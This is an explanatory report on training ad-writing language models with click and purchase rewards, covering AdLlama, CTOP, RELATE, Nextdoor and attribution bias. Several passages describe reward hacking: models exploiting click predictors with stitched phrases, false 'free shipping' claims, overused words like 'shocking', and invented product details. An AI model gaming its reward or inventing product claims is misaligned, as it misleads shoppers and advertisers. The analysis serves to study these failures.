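The larger change may be in who approves the ads. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has described a future where a business supplies a payment card and a goal and AI does the rest. Meta reportedly hoped to reach that point by the end of 2026, but media buyers interviewed for Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) thought it was much further off. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that, as of early October 2026, Meta was still adding tools for human marketers, including tests of creative insights and better conversational guidance.

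Meta has sometimes skipped the approval step already. In June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI said that Meta had enrolled it in an AI image tool without its consent, and PPC Land reported that an ad with a distorted bicycle ran on Instagram for about a week before the problem was discovered. Hayley Owen of the agency Deutsch told Marketing Brew that her team has to "play Whac-A-Mole" to find features that Meta has switched on. Meta says that since March 2026 it has saved advertisers' opt-outs from its automated creative features, so new campaigns no longer switch them back on.

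## How have other companies trained text generators on clicks?

Companies were training models to write ads that get clicks several years before Meta built AdLlama. Most of the early systems used a click rate predicted by a second model as the reward. Alibaba instead used click rates measured in live tests to train a small model called CREATER and later a much larger one called CTOP. Other companies used clicks only to choose among a model's texts, not to train the model.

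### Early systems, 2019 to 2022

In 2019, Hughes, Chang and Zhang trained a model to turn an advertiser's web page into a search ad, using predicted CTR as the reward. Their algorithm, self-critical training, works somewhat like GRPO. The model writes one ad by sampling words from its predictions and another by always choosing the most likely word. If the sampled ad scores higher than the other, training makes the model more likely to write it. In *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* (2021), Wang, Gu and colleagues pointed out that more than 15% of the 2019 system's ads were nonsense, broken or otherwise bad, and that nobody had tested the ads on real users.

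Wang and colleagues at Microsoft built a system for the search engine Bing. Their reward was also a prediction, made by a model trained on 207 million records of users clicking or ignoring an ad. The model scored a randomly chosen clicked ad above an unclicked one about 83% of the time. AdLlama's reward model was 57% accurate, but its task was harder because the ads in each pair differed only in their body text, while Bing's ads also differed in product and search query.

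The Microsoft researchers expected RL to exploit the predictor, either by stringing together fragments of attractive phrases or by promising "free shipping" for a shop that charged for delivery. They therefore added two terms to the reward. One favoured ads that resembled the human-written ad for the same page, and the other penalized certain phrases, for example when they appeared in neither the advertiser's page nor the human ad. They chose these phrases by finding the common words and word pairs that most raised the predicted click rate, then checking them by hand. They report that the finished system significantly increased clicks and revenue on Bing.

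*An Empirical Study of Generating Texts for Search Engine Advertising* (Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a text generator trained at the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent. Its reward added up scores for fluency, relevance to the search keywords and predicted ad quality. The search platform grades an ad's quality from 1 to 10, based partly on the ad's past performance, so clicks affected the reward only indirectly. The live trial covered 104 ads in 11 groups, so chance could have had a large effect on the results. Amazon's CoBART, a headline writer from 2022, also used self-critical training. Chen and colleagues list it among the systems that optimized a predicted CTR or a substitute such as a quality score.

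Wei, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *CREATER*, used measured CTRs. Professional editors wrote two ads from the same customer review, Alibaba ran both, and the researchers kept the pair only if the difference in CTR was statistically significant. This left 43,985 examples from 4,047 advertisers. The model learned to imitate both ads in each pair, with an extra term to favour the winner. One version of this term was

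max(0, γ − [log p(winner) − log p(loser)])

where p is the probability the model gives to a text. With γ = 1, the penalty disappears once the model makes the winner about 2.7 times as probable as the loser. DPO, which other researchers published a year later, also trains directly on winners and losers but measures each probability against the starting model.

In a one-week live test with more than 12,000 advertisers, CREATER's ads had a CTR 6.9% higher than the advertisers' own ads, and each click cost 6.1% less. An older method that also learned from clicks raised CTR by 4.5%. Alibaba did not include a version without click data, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the clicks and how much from basing ads on customer reviews. An offline comparison suggests that the clicks contributed only a small part. On a 100-point measure of word overlap with the winning ads, the extra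 training term that favored winning ads added less than one point, while pre-training on 1.5 million reviews added more than four.

CREATER also invented details. One review praised some fruit for being fresh, sweet and well priced, and the model's ad added that the portion was big and the fruit quenched your thirst. Wei and colleagues present this ad as more attractive than competing ads, but acknowledge elsewhere that the generated texts are not always faithful to the review. Alibaba checked texts before they ran and approved 90% to 95% of them.

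### How CTOP works

CTOP writes product titles for Alibaba's shopping platform. It grew out of the experiment described earlier, in which a model trained by DPO on 50,000 noisy pairs wrote titles that lost to human-written ones more often than they won. Chen and colleagues then changed which titles they tested and how they weighted the results.

To get better candidates, they collected titles that experts had written or that already had a high CTR, and used GPT-4 to analyse the structure of each one. One shoe title, for example, gave the main benefit first, in square brackets, followed by a description that began with the most important keywords. For a new product, the system finds five titles of similar products, and a language model based on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B writes a new title in the style of each. The prompt tells the model not to invent prices, promotions, shipping terms or endorsements.

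Style imitation worked much better than asking a model for many titles at random. As the researchers asked for more titles per product, the share that beat the human-written title fell from 41.0% to 25.9% with random sampling but stayed near 50% with style imitation.

The researchers then made five titles for each of 200,000 products and tested them against the merchants' titles for two weeks, using 5% of the platform's traffic. At the same time they ran a duplicate test, with the same titles and the same amount of traffic, to see which results would repeat. Every generated title that beat its human rival became the winner in a preference pair, which gave about 500,000 pairs. Training then minimized a weighted version of the DPO loss:

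−Σ w · log σ(β · [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

Here y₁ is the generated title, y₂ is the human one, σ is the logistic function, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. The weight w is the product of two numbers:

- The gain coefficient is 2.5 times the title's lead in CTR, divided by the largest lead of any title for the same product.
- The confidence coefficient is 1 if the generated title also won in the duplicate test, and 0.5 if it did not.

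Suppose two generated titles for a kettle beat the merchant's title by 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points. Their gain coefficients are 2.5 and 1.25. If only the second result repeats in the duplicate test, both pairs get a weight of 1.25.

These weights only partly filter out luck. When two titles are equally good, the same one wins both tests half the time, so a pair with no real difference keeps three-quarters of its confidence weight on average. Also, the gain coefficient is always 2.5 for each product's best title, even if that title's lead was tiny.

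The choice of pairs may also have unintentionally taught the model to write less like a merchant, whether or not that helped for a particular product. The researchers discarded the cases where the merchant's title won, so in every remaining pair a machine-written title beat a human-written one, and the model could lower its loss simply by avoiding the merchants' style.

### What the CTOP tests found

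Chen and colleagues compared several methods on a million new products, again for two weeks with 5% of traffic. For each product, they tested one title from each method against the human-written title.

| Method | Share of products where it beat the human title | Change in CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the style of one proven title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the best title per product | 52.3% | +0.92% |
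| Standard DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO with confidence weights | 58.5% | +3.79% |
| CTOP (confidence and gain weights) | 60.2% | +4.76% |

Without training, Qwen wrote clearly worse titles than the merchants did. Most of the improvement came from showing the model a good title to imitate, which narrowed the gap by about nine percentage points before any preference training. Some of those example titles had done well on clicks in the past, so click data helped even at this step.

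The table also includes a comparison missing from the AdLlama trial, between a model that imitates winning texts and one that learns from both winners and losers. Imitation gained 0.92% and standard DPO, which learns from both, gained 3.48%. This is good evidence that preference training can get more out of click data than imitating winners can, although the imitation model saw only one title per product and the researchers give no confidence intervals.

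Standard DPO, which doesn't correct for noise, won 56.0% of comparisons here, up from 42.1% in the first experiment. The difference was the data, which had ten times as many pairs and better candidates. That gain of 14 percentage points is more than three times what the two weights added, so the quantity and quality of the tested titles probably mattered more than the weighting formula.

Alibaba has used CTOP across the platform since late 2024. Under full traffic, its titles have a click-through rate 1.11% higher than human-written titles, less than a quarter of the gain in the test. Chen and colleagues don't explain why the gain is smaller.

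Competition between products on the same page can inflate a test's results. A shopper who wants one kettle may click on whichever title stands out. If only some kettles have improved titles, they take clicks from the others and the test records a large gain. If every kettle has an improved title, the shopper still clicks on about as many kettles as before. The test would then correctly show which title wins but overstate how many extra clicks the platform gets from changing all of them. AdLlama's trial could have the same problem, because its two groups of advertisers competed for the attention of the same Facebook users.

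The CTR gain may also depend on the products and the timing. Popular items account for more of the platform's traffic, and their merchants have had more reason to polish their titles. A new style may attract attention for two weeks and then become familiar. It would help to know the gain by month and by product popularity.

Alibaba's advertising revenue per thousand impressions rose by 1.02%, almost exactly as much as CTR, which implies that revenue per click hardly changed. Advertising revenue is the platform's income, so we can't infer from it whether merchants sold more.

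### Nextdoor's untrained writer

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, emails its users posts that might interest them. Its subject lines used to be the first few words of the post. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the company tried to improve on this with ChatGPT, the new lines often did worse. For one post, the old method produced "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", cut off mid-sentence. ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", which is more informative but got 56% as many clicks per email.

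Nextdoor used ChatGPT through OpenAI's servers and could not easily run RL on it, so it trained a separate reward model by fine-tuning a small version of GPT-3 on about 50,000 comparisons between ChatGPT's subject lines and the old ones. For each new post, ChatGPT writes a subject line, and the reward model determines whether Nextdoor uses that line or the post's first words.

| Method | Change in user sessions, relative to the post's first words |
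|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes a new subject line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts the most interesting part of the post | −2.8% |
| ChatGPT extracts, and the reward model accepts or rejects | +1% |

The last method also raised the number of weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. The reward model produced these gains even though it picked the winner in only 66.85% of comparisons. Always choosing the old subject line would have been right in about 60%. The reported error rates imply that the model accepted ChatGPT's suggestion for only about one post in five. Those posts often had dull openings. One began "Good morning neighbors.", and ChatGPT picked a line from further down about a boyfriend who had left and taken the only car.

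Nextdoor's reward model only has to choose between two subject lines, and when its prediction is uncertain, the user gets the same line as before. This is much easier than the task in Meta's email study, where the ranker had to order fifty candidates and ranked a poor one first. Using Nextdoor's model to choose the best of five ChatGPT lines raised the average predicted score by 42% over using a single line, but in a live test it showed no promising improvement over the choice between two. Zeng and colleagues suspect that a technical difference in that test added noise, but we would also expect this result if higher scores had stopped predicting more clicks.

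Nextdoor also fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model to write subject lines, training it on the winning ones. The reward model scored its output at least as high as the old line in 84% of cases, but most of those lines were identical to the old ones. The post's first words had won most of the comparisons in the training data, so the model had largely learned to copy them. Nextdoor kept using ChatGPT without fine-tuning. The later paper *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's experiments with push notifications and invitation emails.

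A prompted model can sometimes get more clicks than a simple rule. In *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles*, Jobson, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on more than a million lapsed users of the Japanese marketplace Mercari. One group got email titles that the model wrote from the recommended products, and a control group got a fixed template that named the first product. Taps on products inside the emails were 23.6% higher in the group that got the model's titles. The share of people who opened the email, which the title should affect most directly, rose by only 0.46%, and that could be chance. The share of targeted users who bought something did not change detectably. The model had no click training, so click training may not explain every large gain reported in this field.

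### Learning from headline and email tests

Many firms have records of old A/B tests that they could use to fine-tune a model. Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra did this with marketing emails in "Causal Alignment", which *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) cites as an example of using experiments to supervise a language model. Experiments are appealing because the sender decides at random who gets which version, so the season and the audience affect both versions alike.

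*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* proposes a way to correct for outside influences on people's responses when a firm has only ordinary records of what it published and how people responded. Suppose the bookshop puts the word "gift" in its subject lines every December, when people buy more books anyway. Without the correction, a model fine-tuned on those records would learn that "gift" sells books, even if the word made no difference.

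A model trained on randomized tests can still learn a useful pattern and then overdo it. *From What Works to Why It Works*, a study of fine-tuning on A/B-tested headlines, found that standard fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The model also used more exaggerated language and a narrower vocabulary. "Shocking" may well have helped the tested headlines that used it, but a test of one such headline among ordinary ones is weak evidence of how readers would respond to a website where almost half the headlines use the word. As a remedy, the study proposes giving the model tested explanations of why people engage with headlines, such as curiosity about missing information, along with the test results.

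*LOLA* (2024) uses a language model to predict clicks and then corrects the predictions with live results. The standard method for adaptive testing, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), keeps showing whichever headline has the highest plausible click-through rate (CTR). This can include headlines with few showings, because their true CTR could still be high. UCB normally starts with the same estimate for every headline, while LOLA starts with the language model's predictions, so it wastes fewer early showings on weak headlines.

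The researchers evaluated LOLA on data from past headline tests at the website Upworthy. When there were few readers to learn from, both LOLA and the language model alone beat pure testing. As live results accumulated over a longer period, LOLA beat the language model alone by 4% to 5% and UCB by 2% to 3%. Like Nextdoor's system, LOLA doesn't train the text generator, but it can recover from a bad prediction because it keeps updating on readers' clicks.

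### Learning the price and the ad together

All these systems take the product and its price as given. *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (Barro, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a seller should choose the price and the text together, because a more attractive ad can let the seller charge more. It cites a field experiment in which a lender mailed loan offers to more than 50,000 former clients. Showing one example loan instead of four increased demand as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points.

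In their method, a language model (the writer) writes an ad, and a second model (the critic) estimates the chance of a purchase at each price. The seller usually picks the price with the highest expected revenue and sometimes tries another to learn more. The critic is updated on the purchases after each batch of 32 offers, and the writer is updated on them at regular intervals. The writer's reward is the revenue from an offer minus the critic's estimate for the other offers in the batch, with a KL penalty. Unlike AdLlama, the writer learns from responses to its own new texts.

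The buyers, however, were simulated. In one experiment, the researchers set the probability that someone buys a steel bottle to

1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − 4p + 0.8h)))

where p is the price on a scale from 0 to 1, and h is 1 if the ad contains the word "durable" and 0 otherwise. Without the word, the best price is about 0.39 and the expected revenue per offer is 0.14. With it, the best price rises to about 0.48 and the revenue to 0.23. Training raised the share of ads containing "durable" from 82% to 97%, and expected revenue rose by 5.69%. The model had found the word that the researchers had written into the formula. Their largest gain, 55.96%, came from a simulation in which buyers responded to ads that stated the price, and the model learned to state it in 98% of ads instead of 35%.

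In a more realistic simulator, fitted to listings from the online marketplace Avito, the method gained 5.81% and raised revenue for 91 of 100 products. Sellers chose the words and prices in those listings, so the simulator could overestimate the effect of a phrase that was common in ads for well-kept laptops, when the laptops' condition was what mattered. The experiments show only that the method can learn text and prices together from simulated purchases, not how real buyers would respond. AdLlama and CTOP learned from clicks, while Baidu's system RELATE uses predicted conversion rates but does not set prices.

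### What vendors claim

Companies that sell marketing software also advertise systems that learn from customers, usually with less detail. Aampe (2025), which sells software for personalizing messages, claims on its blog that its agent learns over time to fit content to each user's preferences. The post doesn't specify what any text-writing model is trained on, or whether customers' clicks change the model itself. It describes "individualized decisions about how to populate a message or app screen", which a system could make by choosing among finished texts.

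### The results side by side

The gains in the table below are not comparable because their baselines and measures differ. A fixed template is easier to beat than titles that merchants have polished for years, and a tap inside an email is worth less than a sale. Only the two CTOP rows share a baseline and a measure, but they differ in duration and traffic. Except for LOLA and the pricing study, each result comes from a company testing its own system.

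| System | Reward or other use of clicks | Baseline | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama, Jiang and colleagues | Reward model trained on CTR pairs | Meta's earlier model | CTR over ten weeks | +6.7% |
| CREATER, Wei and colleagues | Measured CTR pairs | Advertisers' own text | CTR over one week | +6.9% |
| CTOP in testing, Chen and colleagues | Weighted pairs from measured CTR | Human-written titles | CTR over two weeks | +4.76% |
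| CTOP under full traffic, Chen and colleagues | Weighted pairs from measured CTR | Human-written titles | CTR since late 2024 | +1.11% |
| Nextdoor, Zeng and colleagues | Reward model accepts or rejects texts; writer untrained | First words of the post | User sessions | +1% |
| Mercari, Jobson and colleagues | None; prompting only | Fixed template | Taps on products in emails | +23.6% |
| *LOLA* | Predicted clicks, corrected by results; writer untrained | Standard UCB testing | Performance on past Upworthy tests | +2% to 3% |
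| Joint pricing, Barro and colleagues | Revenue from simulated purchases | Same model before training, with the same pricing rule | Revenue in the Avito simulator | +5.81% |

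## What changes when the reward is a purchase instead of a click?

The bookshop owner advertises to sell books, so purchases are a better measure of her ads than clicks. Suppose her plain ad gets 3,100 clicks and 62 purchases from 100,000 impressions. With the same number of impressions, a teasing line, "You'll never guess what's in our window", gets 5,000 clicks but only 50 purchases, because most of the visitors are just curious. A model trained on clicks would learn to write the teasing line, while one trained on CTCVR, the share of impressions that lead to both a click and a purchase, would learn to write the plain ad. However, a false claim that sold books would still earn a high reward under CTCVR.

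AdLlama, CREATER and CTOP all learned from clicks anyway, because purchases are much harder to learn from.

### Rare, delayed and hard to attribute

*Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports 8.95 billion impressions, 324 million clicks and 1.77 million conversions in logs of product recommendations from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. That is one conversion for every 183 clicks, or about every 5,000 impressions, among people who were already on a shopping site.

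Purchases also lag behind clicks. Someone who clicks on Monday may buy on Friday, and if the company trains its model on Wednesday, that click counts as a failure. Waiting longer gives more accurate labels, but the model then learns from older ads. An early cut-off can also favour the wrong text. A line that prompts impulse buying will look better on Wednesday than one that attracts people who compare prices first, even if the second line has sold more by the weekend. Ma and colleagues mention the delay but treat it as tolerable in their system.

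The company then has to decide which ad gets credit for a purchase. A common rule, last-click attribution, credits the last ad the person clicked, if they clicked it within a set period, often seven days. If someone saw the bookshop's ad without clicking it, remembered the name and later typed in the web address, the ad gets no credit for what they buy.

The platform also depends on the advertiser to report the purchase. Facebook advertisers put a small piece of code, called a conversion pixel, on pages of their websites, and a pixel on the order-confirmation page reports a purchase when that page loads (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, *Close Enough?*, 2022). Advertisers choose which events to track, and many track something easier to get than a sale. About a quarter of the 1,673 outcomes in the study were purchases. The others included page views, searches and items added to a shopping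 cart.

### Learning from every impression

Training a model on the people who clicked, to learn which of them bought, is the obvious way to predict conversions, but it causes sample selection bias. It discards 96% of Taobao's impressions, and the platform needs predictions for all of them. Some products have hardly any clicks from some groups of users, so the model has to extrapolate from other data in those cases.

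The entire-space model of Ma and colleagues learns from every impression instead. One network predicts the chance of a click (pCTR), and another predicts the chance of a purchase after a click (pCVR). Their product is the predicted CTCVR (pCTCVR). Training minimizes the sum of two penalties over all impressions:

Σ ℓ(click, pCTR) + Σ ℓ(click and purchase, pCTR × pCVR)

Here ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose the model predicts a 3% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a purchase after a click, so their product, pCTCVR, is 0.06%. If the person ignores the ad, the penalties on the click prediction and pCTCVR are 0.03 and 0.0006. If the person clicks and buys, they are 3.5 and 7.4, so a single purchase has a large effect on training. The purchase network has no target of its own and learns only through pCTCVR, which can be compared with a recorded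 outcome for every impression.

The two networks also share what they learn about users and products, so the plentiful click data supplements the scarce purchase data. On a public sample of the Taobao logs, the entire-space model ranked a random impression that led to a purchase above one that did not 65.3% of the time, compared with 62.1% for a conventional model and 64.4% for the entire-space model without sharing. Most of the gain therefore came from training on all impressions. The exact design may not matter much. O'Brien and Liu (2021), in *An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction*, tested several such models on app-install ads at Twitter and found that they gained similar amounts from the click data.

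*Entire Space Counterfactual Learning for Reliable Content Recommendations* (2022) argues that the estimate of pCVR is still open to selection bias, because nobody can observe whether people who didn't click would have bought if they had. This is less of a problem for a system that uses CTCVR as its reward, since every impression either led to a click and a purchase or didn't. A bigger problem for a model that writes ads is that the predictor learns from old ads but has to score new ones, as with AdLlama.

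### How RELATE works

The Chinese search company Baidu used a predictor of this kind to train RELATE, a language model that writes titles and descriptions for search ads (Wang, Luo and colleagues, *RELATE*, February 2026). The model's prompt contains the user's search query and information about the ad, such as the keyword the advertiser bid on and the content of the advertiser's page.

The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and a dataset of 400,000 real search ads. They trained it with GRPO, generating five ads per prompt. (The paper expands GRPO as "Generalized Reward-based Policy Optimization", but the correct name is group relative policy optimization.)

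Baidu's main reward is predicted CTCVR, the estimated probability that a user will click an ad and then convert, because a newly written ad has no sales record. Pinterest also used GRPO with conversions, but it could use recorded ones. In *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which advertiser a user would buy from next, and the logs contain the right answer.

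Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate their predictor is. Like Meta's reward model trained on raw CTR, it may have learned little about wording. GRPO partly compensates by comparing each ad's score with the average for its group, which removes much of the influence of the query and product that all five ads share. The remaining differences come from how the predictor scores the wording, and those scores may be inaccurate.

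RELATE also rewards quality and diversity. The quality rewards favour ads that have the right length and format, match the product, contain no factual errors and avoid exaggerated or misleading claims. The diversity reward penalizes stock phrases the model overuses, because users tire of the same wording. The researchers first describe quality and diversity as minimum standards that every ad must meet. In training, however, they combine all the rewards into one, so a strong score on one measure can make up for a weak score on another.

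RELATE applies some penalties to single words. Suppose five headlines for the same query earn overall rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. GRPO subtracts the mean (0.4) and divides by the standard deviation (0.14), so every word in the best headline gets an advantage of +1.41, and training makes those words more likely. If the headline contains a blacklisted word such as "guaranteed", RELATE subtracts a penalty from that word's advantage alone. With a penalty of 2, the advantage of "guaranteed" drops to −0.59, so training makes it less likely while still making the headline's other words more likely. If RELATE instead took 0.3 off the whole headline's reward, the headline would fall below the group's average, and training would make every word in it less likely.

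### What the live test found

| Model | Ads that passed Baidu's compliance screening | Diversity score | Live CTCVR relative to the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old production model | 73.00% | 0.75 | baseline |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 82.70% | 0.72 | +5.25% |
| RELATE | 93.98% | 0.82 | +9.19% |

The 9.19% gain in CTCVR that Wang and colleagues emphasize is over a model that Baidu had already replaced. The replacement, a version of Qwen3-8B trained by supervised fine-tuning, had raised CTCVR by 5.25%. If the two live results are comparable, RELATE's gain over the replacement is about 3.7% (1.0919 / 1.0525). Wang and colleagues describe the 9.19% gain as statistically significant but give no test length, sample size or confidence interval.

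We also can't tell from the test whether rewarding purchases works better than rewarding clicks. Both earlier models imitated ads with strong click records, whereas RELATE used RL and several new constraints as well as predicted conversions. To isolate the effect of the reward, Baidu would have needed to test a version of RELATE trained on predicted CTR. The paper also doesn't report CTR and CVR separately, and since CTCVR is their product, clicks alone could account for the whole gain. If the bookshop's CTR rose from 3.1% to 3.4% and its CVR stayed at 2%, its CTCVR would rise by about as much as RELATE's did.

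In a blind comparison of 300 pairs of ads, human raters preferred RELATE's ad in 49% of pairs and the fine-tuned model's in 9%, and rated the rest equal. They judged correctness and natural expression, not whether the ad would make them buy. The paper's sample ads suggest what the raters may have liked. For a search about the most effective way to lose weight, an earlier model's ad mentioned a 90-day renewal cycle of fat cells, while RELATE's recommended losing 0.5 to 1 kg a week and gave a daily calorie range. RELATE also wrote more urgent copy, such as a title telling parents to "Seize the Critical Window for Vision Correction".

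### The price of the constraints

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the system with some of the rewards removed, which shows how the rewards compete. The table gives each version's scores after 150 training steps. Structural quality covers length and format, and semantic quality covers correctness, relevance and risk control.

| Rewards used | Structural quality | Predicted CTCVR | Diversity | Semantic quality |
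|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.937 | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| + predicted CTCVR | 0.834 | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| + diversity | 0.824 | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| + semantic quality | 0.812 | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| + word-level penalties (RELATE) | 0.815 | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward to the length and format rules more than tripled predicted CTCVR, but cut diversity by more than half and semantic quality by a quarter. The model repeated wording that the predictor scored highly, and its text became less accurate, less relevant or riskier.

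The full system brought diversity and semantic quality back above their earlier levels, but its predicted CTCVR was only 0.203%. That preserved less than a quarter of the increase that the conversion reward had produced on its own. The diversity reward lowered predicted CTCVR by 0.130 percentage points and the semantic rewards lowered it by another 0.136, while the word-level penalties raised it by 0.019. That last change is small, and the paper reports no repeat runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

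Predicted CTCVR was 55% lower with the constraints (0.203% versus 0.450%), but they probably reduced real conversions by much less. The model was trained to raise this predictor's scores, and repetitive text with a very high score is a typical sign of overoptimization. The predictor also scores one ad at a time, so its scores may not reflect the effect of showing users the same phrases repeatedly. The extra rewards also slowed the rise in predicted CTCVR, so more training might have closed some of the gap. Only a live test of the less constrained version could show how many real sales the constraints prevented, and Baidu had good reason not to run ads that it expected to break its own rules.

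### Would the buyers have bought anyway?

Even when a purchase follows a click, the ad may not have caused it. Suppose Facebook can show the bookshop's ad to 100,000 people, and 60 of them buy a book. It withholds the ad from another 100,000 people chosen at random, and 45 of them buy one. The ad's incremental effect is 15 purchases. If 20 of the 60 buyers had clicked the ad in the week before they bought, last-click attribution would credit the ad with 20 purchases, a third more than it caused.

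Last-click attribution also overcounted conversions, on average, in a large study of Meta's ads. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, analysed 2,226 outcomes from 998 experiments of this kind, run by US advertisers in late 2019 and early 2020. Moakler works for Meta, and Gordon and Zettelmeyer used to work there part-time. On average, seven-day last-click attribution credited the ads with 1.33 times as many conversions per dollar as they caused. The ratio was 1.2 in e-commerce, 1.5 in retail and 2.0 in travel, where about half of the credited conversions would have happened without the ad.

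An error of this size need not harm a reward model if it is the same for every text, because the model only has to rank texts correctly. In the Meta study, campaigns with more last-click conversions per dollar did usually have more incremental ones (the rank correlation was 0.89). But those campaigns sold different products and counted different outcomes, from page views to purchases, which could account for much of the agreement. Two wordings of the same ad are harder to rank, especially if they attract different customers:

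| Text | Credited purchases | Would have happened anyway | Caused by the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Welcome back! Your next book is waiting." | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| "New in town? Come and browse." | 50 | 20 | 30 |

These invented numbers illustrate how training on recorded purchases could go wrong. The first text has a higher CTCVR because it appeals to regular customers, but the second produces more than twice as many extra sales.

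Statistical adjustment doesn't reliably show how many purchases an ad caused. *Close Enough?* used 663 Facebook experiments to test whether comparing people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't could recover the ad's effect, given more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. In the experiments, ads increased purchases and other final outcomes by a median of 5%. The better of two adjustment methods put that median at 24%, and the other put it at 64%.

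Experiments give more trustworthy answers, but they need a lot of people. Each of these experiments had at least a million people in the group that could see the ad, yet the lift in final outcomes was statistically significant in only about 60% of cases. Running such an experiment for every candidate headline would be impractical.

A company could instead train a predictor on the experiments it already has. Gordon and colleagues did this for whole campaigns, using information such as targeting, spending and last-click conversions. Their predictor explained 88% of the variation in incremental conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for the raw last-click figures. It explained 37% when trained on only 50 experiments. Amazon uses a version of the method to measure ads, and Meta developed a similar one independently. But the study's predictor didn't use the ad's wording, so it couldn't serve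 as a reward for a text generator without new experiments that vary the text.

Search ads, which RELATE writes, may be a harder case. People on Facebook are mostly there to browse, while someone who searches for a product often already intends to buy it. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran large field experiments at eBay and found that search ads returned only a fraction of what non-experimental methods had estimated. Ads on brand keywords, which appear when someone searches for a name like "eBay", had no measurable short-term benefit. Those people could click the ordinary link to the site instead. A little-known clinic or shop may gain more from its ads than eBay did, so the result may not hold for Baidu's advertisers.

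If Baidu assigned users to the models at random, better text probably did cause the extra conversions recorded in RELATE's live test. But some of those buyers might have bought anyway after reaching the advertiser through an ordinary search result, and clicked the ad instead because it was more appealing. Their purchases would raise CTCVR without giving the advertiser any extra sales. To rule this out, Baidu would have to compare the advertiser's total sales to each group of users, including sales to people who never clicked an ad.

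### Returns and cancellations

A reward based on purchases recorded when the confirmation page loads doesn't account for anything that happens afterwards, such as returns. Suppose one description of a coat brings in 100 orders, but customers send 30 back because the coat is thinner than they expected. A plainer description brings in 90 orders and 5 returns. The shop keeps 70 sales with the first description and 85 with the second, but a reward based on orders would be higher for the first. Free trials have a similar problem when people sign up and cancel before paying.

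Wang and colleagues never define a conversion, so RELATE's gain could consist of orders, sign-ups or enquiries. They also don't mention returns or cancellations. A company could subtract returned orders before training, but it would have to wait for the return period to end. With a 30-day return policy, the model would learn only from ads at least a month old.

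## Does text that wins more clicks persuade better?

Clicks and purchases show what people did after seeing an ad, but not what they thought of it. Persuading someone means using a message to change what they believe, want or do. Every ad that gets a click has therefore persuaded someone in a narrow sense, because clicking is something a person does. It is harder to tell whether the ad also changed their opinion of the product or made them want it.

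### Five routes to a click

The bookshop owner could raise her CTR in at least five ways. She could put part of her text in capitals so that people notice it as they scroll. "Second-hand cookbooks, half price" would attract people who already wanted a cheap cookbook. "You'll never guess what's in our window" would make people curious. "Now open on Sundays" would give people new information. And "Ten pages before bed and you'll sleep better" might make someone who had no plans to buy a book want one.

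The sleep line is clearly an attempt at persuasion. Capitals and cheap cookbooks barely change people's opinions or wants, and curiosity only makes people want to see the window. Informing is harder to classify, because learning that the shop opens on Sundays changes a belief and may change someone's plans for the day. The classification matters because the most persuasive chatbots tested so far persuade largely by supplying facts, or claims that look like facts.

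A click log doesn't record which route an ad took. Here are two invented headlines with the same CTR:

| | "Open until 9 tonight, next to the station" | "The novel your friends will be arguing about" |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Clicks | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Clicks from people who already wanted a book | 3,300 | 1,300 |
| People who wanted a book because of the ad but didn't click | 0 | 4,000 |

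The second headline made 6,000 people want a book and the first made nobody want one, but the log contains only impressions and clicks, so a reward model trained on it would learn to score the two equally. If the first headline had drawn 3,400 clicks, it would have become the preferred text. The 4,000 people whom the second headline persuaded but who didn't click would count against it.

Jiang and colleagues tested Meta's AdLlama only on direct-response ads, which ask for an immediate action such as a purchase or a sign-up. They left out brand ads, which aim to make people aware of a product and don't seek clicks.

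### What economists think advertising does

Economists have two main accounts of why advertising works. In the informative account, which owes much to George Stigler's work in the 1960s, buyers know what they like but not what is on sale, where, or at what price, and ads make this easier to find out. In the persuasive account, which John Kenneth Galbraith popularized in the 1950s, ads change what people like, so they want a product or brand they would otherwise have ignored.

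If the informative account is right, a click usually means that an ad reached someone it could help. Training on clicks should teach a model to state the product, the price and other details that help people recognize an offer that suits them. The gains should be small among regular customers, who already know most of this. People who click should buy at least as often as before.

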